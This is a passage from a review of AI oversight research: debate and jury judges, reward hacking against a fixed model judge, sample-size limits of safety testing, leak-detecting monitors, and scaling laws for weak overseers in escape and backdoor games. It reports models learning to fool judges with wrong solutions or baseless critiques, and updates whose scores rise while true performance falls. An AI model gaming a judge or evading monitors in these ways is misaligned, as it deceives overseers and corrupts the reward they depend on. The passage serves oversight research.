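| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The accuracy of people who saw a consultancy instead did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41% to 57.6%, but its effect may be smaller than it looks, because people who gave up their first opinion and guessed would also have risen from 41% to 50%. The 57.6% figure comes from about 90 people, so its margin of error is roughly ten points.

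Debate sometimes strengthened AI judges' errors instead of correcting them. After reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate when its instructions contained a true belief and less accurate when they contained a false one. Putting a belief in the instructions is an artificial way to create a bias, but the result shows that a judge can read both sides and still become less accurate.

### Can a jury correct a shared bias?

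Adding judges helps if their errors are independent and each judge is right more than half the time. A majority vote of seven independent judges is right 71% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 29% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, majority votes among people were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly better than panels of three, but the mix of models mattered. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%.

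### Training against a fixed judge

During training, a debater gets many chances to discover what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the only source of reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

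This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. In a similar study that year, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to deceive the judge with baseless objections.

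Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They could measure this exploitation because they knew the correct answers to the mathematics problems. Debate is meant for tasks where developers would not have the answers, so they might not notice which of the judge's weaknesses a debater had found.

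## When can a weak overseer certify a property that a stronger observer could refute?

An overseer who doesn't have the correct answers often has to argue by comparison: none of its tests can tell the new system from a safe one, so the new system is safe enough to use. This argument has five premises:

1. The system that serves as the reference is safe.
2. The overseer can run a test that detects the harm.
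3. The samples it tests match real use.
4. The advantage of its best test is small enough for the number of uses.
5. Nobody has optimised the system to pass the overseer's tests.

If any of these is false, a system may pass everything the overseer can try and still fail a stronger observer's test.

### What carries over from a safe reference

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI assistant ever shows customers somebody else's card number. The bank has a class of tests, one of which is a short program that compares each reply with the bank's records. If no test in the class can distinguish the assistant's replies from a trusted system's with an advantage above ε, the two systems leak card numbers at rates that differ by at most ε. The same holds for any other harm that a test in the class can detect from a reply, even one the bank hasn't thought of.

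The comparison limits only the difference between the systems:

(rate of harm in the new system) ≤ (rate of harm in the reference) + ε

An assistant that nobody can distinguish from the bank's human staff can still make as many mistakes as they do. If the staff send 1 message in 200 to the wrong customer, the assistant's rate of misdirected messages can be as high as 0.5% plus ε.

The reference can also change, because companies often compare a new version with the previous one instead of the original. If ε is 0.01 for each comparison, the hybrid argument allows a difference of up to 0.2 from the original after 20 versions. The changes can all go in the same direction. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of updates in which every version scores higher than the last on an evaluation of limited length, while its true performance gets worse.

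### Harms that one reply can't reveal

Some harms can be seen only by comparing two runs of a system. Suppose a company's assistant serves many customers from the same computers, and a fault makes it show one customer another's address. An overseer who reads only the reply sees an ordinary address whether or not it belongs to the right customer. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, formalized this by drawing two values at random from the same list and tossing a coin to decide which customer each belongs to. Replies with and without a leak then have the same distribution, so no monitor that reads a single reply can detect a leak better than by guessing.

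The overseer can detect the leak by changing the other customer's data, repeating the request and checking whether the answer changes. Xu tested up to nine language models as monitors, with and without an explicit rule for making this comparison. Each score is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved, so guessing gives 50%.

| What the monitor has | Without a rule | With a rule |
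|---|---|---|
| One reply | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining the second run |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

The monitors needed both the evidence and the rule. Without a rule, they often failed to use evidence they already had. In another experiment, the leaked value was the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, but the nine models averaged 60.9%. Asking whether the value was the right kind raised the average of seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%.

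Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts. Let TV be the total variation distance between clean and harmful samples, K the largest advantage possible with the overseer's knowledge, and A the monitor's score. Then

1 − A = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − K) + (½ + ½K − A)

For example, with TV = 0.8, K = 0.5 and a score of 60%, the monitor falls 40 points short of 100%. No monitor of these samples could avoid losing 10 of those points. More knowledge could recover 15, and better use of existing knowledge could recover the other 15.

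Even with two runs, the overseer has to decide what to compare. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in details mentioned in passing. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in those details but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

### Which properties can a small test check?

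Dwork and Tankala give a general answer for tests that see only a few random samples. They consider an unknown function f that labels every string of n bits 0 or 1. The strings could be requests to an AI system, labeled 1 if the system's answer is harmful. A tester receives m random strings with their labels. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if f has a given property, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if f is far from having it, meaning that more than a fraction δ of all labels would have to change. In all other cases, the tester may give either answer.

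They proved that, for a fixed m and up to the tolerance δ, a small circuit can do this exactly when the property depends only on averages over an efficiently computable partition. In other words:

- the strings fall into a fixed number of groups;
- a small circuit can work out which group a string belongs to;
- only the share of 1s in each group decides whether f has the property.

These conditions are enough because the tester can sort its samples into groups, estimate the share of 1s in each, and look up whether this combination is acceptable. To prove that the conditions are also necessary, Dwork and Tankala replace f with a simple simulator that the tester can't distinguish from f, then replace the tester with a simple imitation. The simulator's labels are slightly more complex than the tester, so the imitation has to be a supersimulator.

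The property "at most 1% of answers are harmful in each of ten languages" qualifies because a small program can recognise the language of a request and the harm rates are averages. "No answer is ever harmful" also qualifies, but only because of the tolerance, which allows the tester to accept a system that gives harmful answers to a fraction δ of requests.

One property that doesn't qualify is "no answer is harmful for requests in S", where S is a random half of all possible strings. A system that does harm only outside S has this property, and a system that does harm only inside S is far from having it. But S has no pattern, so to a small circuit, whether an answer is harmful looks like a coin toss in both systems. An observer with a complete list of S could distinguish the two systems using a handful of samples.

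Under the theorem, a property is testable if some small circuit can test it, even if the overseer can't find that circuit. For example, if a pseudorandom function with a secret key determines S, a small circuit containing the key can test the property, but an overseer without the key can't run the test.

For other properties, what an observer can check depends on its access to the program. Suppose a lender's program should make the same decision whatever name is on the application. A few random applications will almost never include two that differ only in the name, so even an observer with unlimited computing power may be unable to check this from samples. An overseer who can query the program can submit each application under two names. If more than 5% of all decisions would have to change to make the program consistent, more than 10% of these pairs get different decisions. Testing 30 random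 pairs then reveals the inconsistency with a probability of about 96%.

### When the samples don't match real use

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists two requirements besides sample size, because a test can have enough samples and still cover the wrong situations. The test inputs must represent real use, and the system's good behaviour must extend beyond the inputs in the test.

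*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a common kind of test whose conditions can differ from real use. Evaluators divide a dangerous task into steps, start an AI agent at the beginning of each step and see whether it succeeds. To draw conclusions about real use, they have to assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step there than in the test, whatever has happened before. They can't check this assumption with the test itself.

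An estimate that combines the success rates of separate steps can be wrong even if each rate is right on average. Suppose a task has two steps, and an agent succeeds at each if and only if the network runs an outdated program, as 10% of networks do. Evaluators who test each step on a new random network will measure a 10% success rate for both, which suggests a 1% chance of completing the task. In real use, both steps take place on the same network, so the chance is 10%. Replaying real conversations reduces such differences between testing and real use, but it covers only situations that have already occurred.

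### How many uses can a small advantage cover?

Suppose the reference never does harm and ε is 0.001. The new system then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm in each use. The chance of at least one harm in k uses is at most kε, which reaches 100% at 1,000 uses and is useless as a bound from there on. If the uses are independent, a slightly better bound is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is 63% after 1,000 uses and 95% after 3,000. To keep the chance of any harm below 1% over a million uses, the overseer needs an ε of about one in 100 million.

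Testing can't easily establish such a small rate. A system that fails with probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. Drug regulators use this calculation, called the rule of three, when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. Excluding failure rates above 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

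Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change the odds between some failure rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result changes the odds between 1% and 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The factor is only 1.3 for the odds between 0.1% and 0.05%. Even 100,000 clean trials change the odds by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

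Tests that better distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones need far fewer trials. If a search for harmful behaviour would succeed on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful search divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If it would succeed on 90% of both, an unsuccessful search leaves the odds unchanged. Kaur therefore considers the rate of successful attacks, which many evaluators report, a poor measure of a test's value.

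Jones and colleagues get more out of each query by estimating how likely it is to produce the harmful behaviour, even when the actual answer is harmless. Their forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate this probability, p, for every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
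4. Extend the line to find the most dangerous queries to expect among a much larger number.

One set of experiments used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method is a big improvement on counting failures, but it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. The ten highest scores also vary from one test set to the next.

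For a task with several steps, the number of attempts for which a clean record can rule out a likely success also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of four steps. It could still have an 8.8% chance of success per step, because an agent that good would fail all 40 tries 2.5% of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that from any given start is about 1 in 17,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent then has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

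### Why a training target makes a poor test

If a system is indistinguishable from a safe one for every test in a class, it doesn't matter how its developers achieved this. But an overseer can run only some of the tests and has to infer the results of the others, and optimisation makes that inference less reliable.

Suppose each unsafe version of a system has an independent 1% chance of passing a safety test. A developer who keeps revising the system until an unsafe version passes has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. The test still catches 99% of randomly chosen unsafe systems, but the developer is selecting for versions that pass.

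*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect with small language models learning school mathematics. Their only reward was the approval of another model, which saw the solutions but not the correct answers. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In the worst pairing, approval rose from 62% to 100% and accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Accuracy didn't rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. A typical wrong solution was correct up to the final sum, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

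The judge did not cause all of this. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no detectable gain.

A held-out test, which plays no part in training, can restore the lost information, but only if its errors differ from those of the test used in training. The approval rates above come from 200 problems that the models had not trained on. The same judge marked the solutions and made the same mistakes, so only a comparison with the correct answers exposed the wrong ones. In the example with the 1% error, a second test with independent errors would stop 99% of the unsafe systems that passed the first. But if the developer uses the second test's results to decide what to revise next, it becomes a training target as well.

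Moser and colleagues proved a more general limit for systems that propose changes to themselves. No automatic check can accept every change that is an improvement and reject every other change. For any check, a changed system could run the check on itself, then perform badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. The limit also holds for checks that use random choices and are allowed to err up to a third of the time.

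The theorem applies only if the proposed system can run or predict the check and the system's performance can depend on the result. A check that examines a limited number of changes for a limited time can be reliable for that period. The series of updates that get worse while their scores improve shows that such a check may still be a poor guide to what happens later.

### Examining old records with new tests

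An overseer can also store the evidence for later observers to examine. Better tests may then find a difference that today's tests can't, just as stored messages in Goldwasser and Micali's cipher would become readable if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers. If the distributions are identical, as with the one-time pad, no later test can tell them apart.

The later observer doesn't have to be more capable. Before publishing the results on leaks between customers, Xu asked two leading language models to check an earlier version of the test material, and they approved all 40 scenarios. Xu then ran a simple statistical test, which showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where such a comparison made sense. A pattern at least that uneven would arise by chance about once in 37,000 times. A monitor could therefore have done better than guessing by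 always suspecting the larger or later value. Correcting the material overturned three of Xu's findings.

Researchers can also use stored answers to correct their measurements. Wang rechecked 300 answers that the judge had approved and the marking program had counted as wrong. In 17 cases the program had misread the answer.

The contents of the record limit what a later observer can find. Stored replies won't reveal Xu's leaks unless the record also shows which value belonged to which customer. An overseer who keeps a copy of the model and the environment it ran in can ask new questions later, which a transcript alone doesn't allow. Later examination can't prevent harm that has already happened, but it can still affect whether people keep using the system.

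### Measured oversight across ability gaps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. They used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Each model had a general rating, based on how people compare models' answers, and separate ratings for supervising and for resisting supervision in each game. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers fitted lines showing how the two game ratings change with general ability, then used them to calculate the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

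The calculation allows supervision in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage must succeed, so three stages that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall success rate of 51%. The figures in the table assume the number of stages that gives the highest overall success rate.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer succeeds |
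|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Supervised system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The percentages are extrapolated from simple games with early-2025 models, so they don't estimate how often real supervision would fail. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Overseers found the working faults no harder to spot when a stronger model had written them.

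Newer experiments suggest that the ability gap alone doesn't determine how well oversight works. In Wang's 12 pairings, the better a judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones before training, the less thoroughly the model fooled it (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the ability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged.

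The method of supervision can matter more than the size of the overseer. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether models with 7 to 72 billion parameters could detect deception by agents in the same size range. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew. A method that turns the judgement into formal checks stayed above 90% accuracy, even when a 7-billion-parameter judge supervised a 72-billion-parameter agent. Formal checks require someone to express the deception as a condition that a program can verify.

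More reasoning also seems to help overseers. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five models monitored AI agents and could intervene at checkpoints. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, improved the agents' results by 27.5 points after a deduction for interruptions. That was statistically indistinguishable from the best result, 29.1 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol and the other two models were at least six points behind, though not all of these differences were significant. The two leaders wrote about 8,700 and 5,900 tokens of reasoning and output per checkpoint, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

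Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of argument can partly compensate for a weaker judge. When they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, the model learned to fool it faster. Letting the model reply to its critic raised accuracy almost to the level achieved with a judge that could reason but saw no reply.

All these results come from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

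### How a weak overseer can gain reach

A customer who buys answers from a large AI model usually can't run the model to check that the provider really used it. The provider could supply a full cryptographic proof, but for a model with 13 billion parameters this takes around 15 minutes per answer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a cheaper check:

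1. The provider computes the answer and commits to every intermediate value in the network, so that it can't change any of them later.
2. The customer picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input.
3. The provider reveals the values that feed into this path, and the customer recalculates each step.

The path must stay secret until the provider has committed, or the provider could prepare correct values for that path alone. The check cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Its security depends on the conjecture that false records contain errors along most paths, which held in experiments with an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model. In a second version, the customer asks two providers and traces any disagreement back to a single step, much as in a debate. Both versions can establish that the right model produced an answer, but not that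 the answer is safe.

The filter theorems rule out a method that works for every model, but in particular cases an overseer can extend what it is able to check. The table lists five ways to do this and what each one assumes.

| Route | Example | Required assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More access | Repeating a request with another customer's data changed, as in Xu's experiments | The system behaves the same way in the extra runs, and the overseer knows what to compare |
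| Private randomness | The secret path in the check by Anchuri and colleagues | The system can't predict the choice, and a false result contains errors in many places |
| A checkable proof | A completed Sudoku grid, or a cryptographic proof of a computation | The system can produce the proof, and the proven statement covers the harm |
| Opposed systems | Debate, or two competing providers | At least one side is honest and able to locate the error, and the judge decides the last step correctly |
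| Identical test conditions | Replayed real conversations | The system can't detect the remaining differences, and future use resembles past use |
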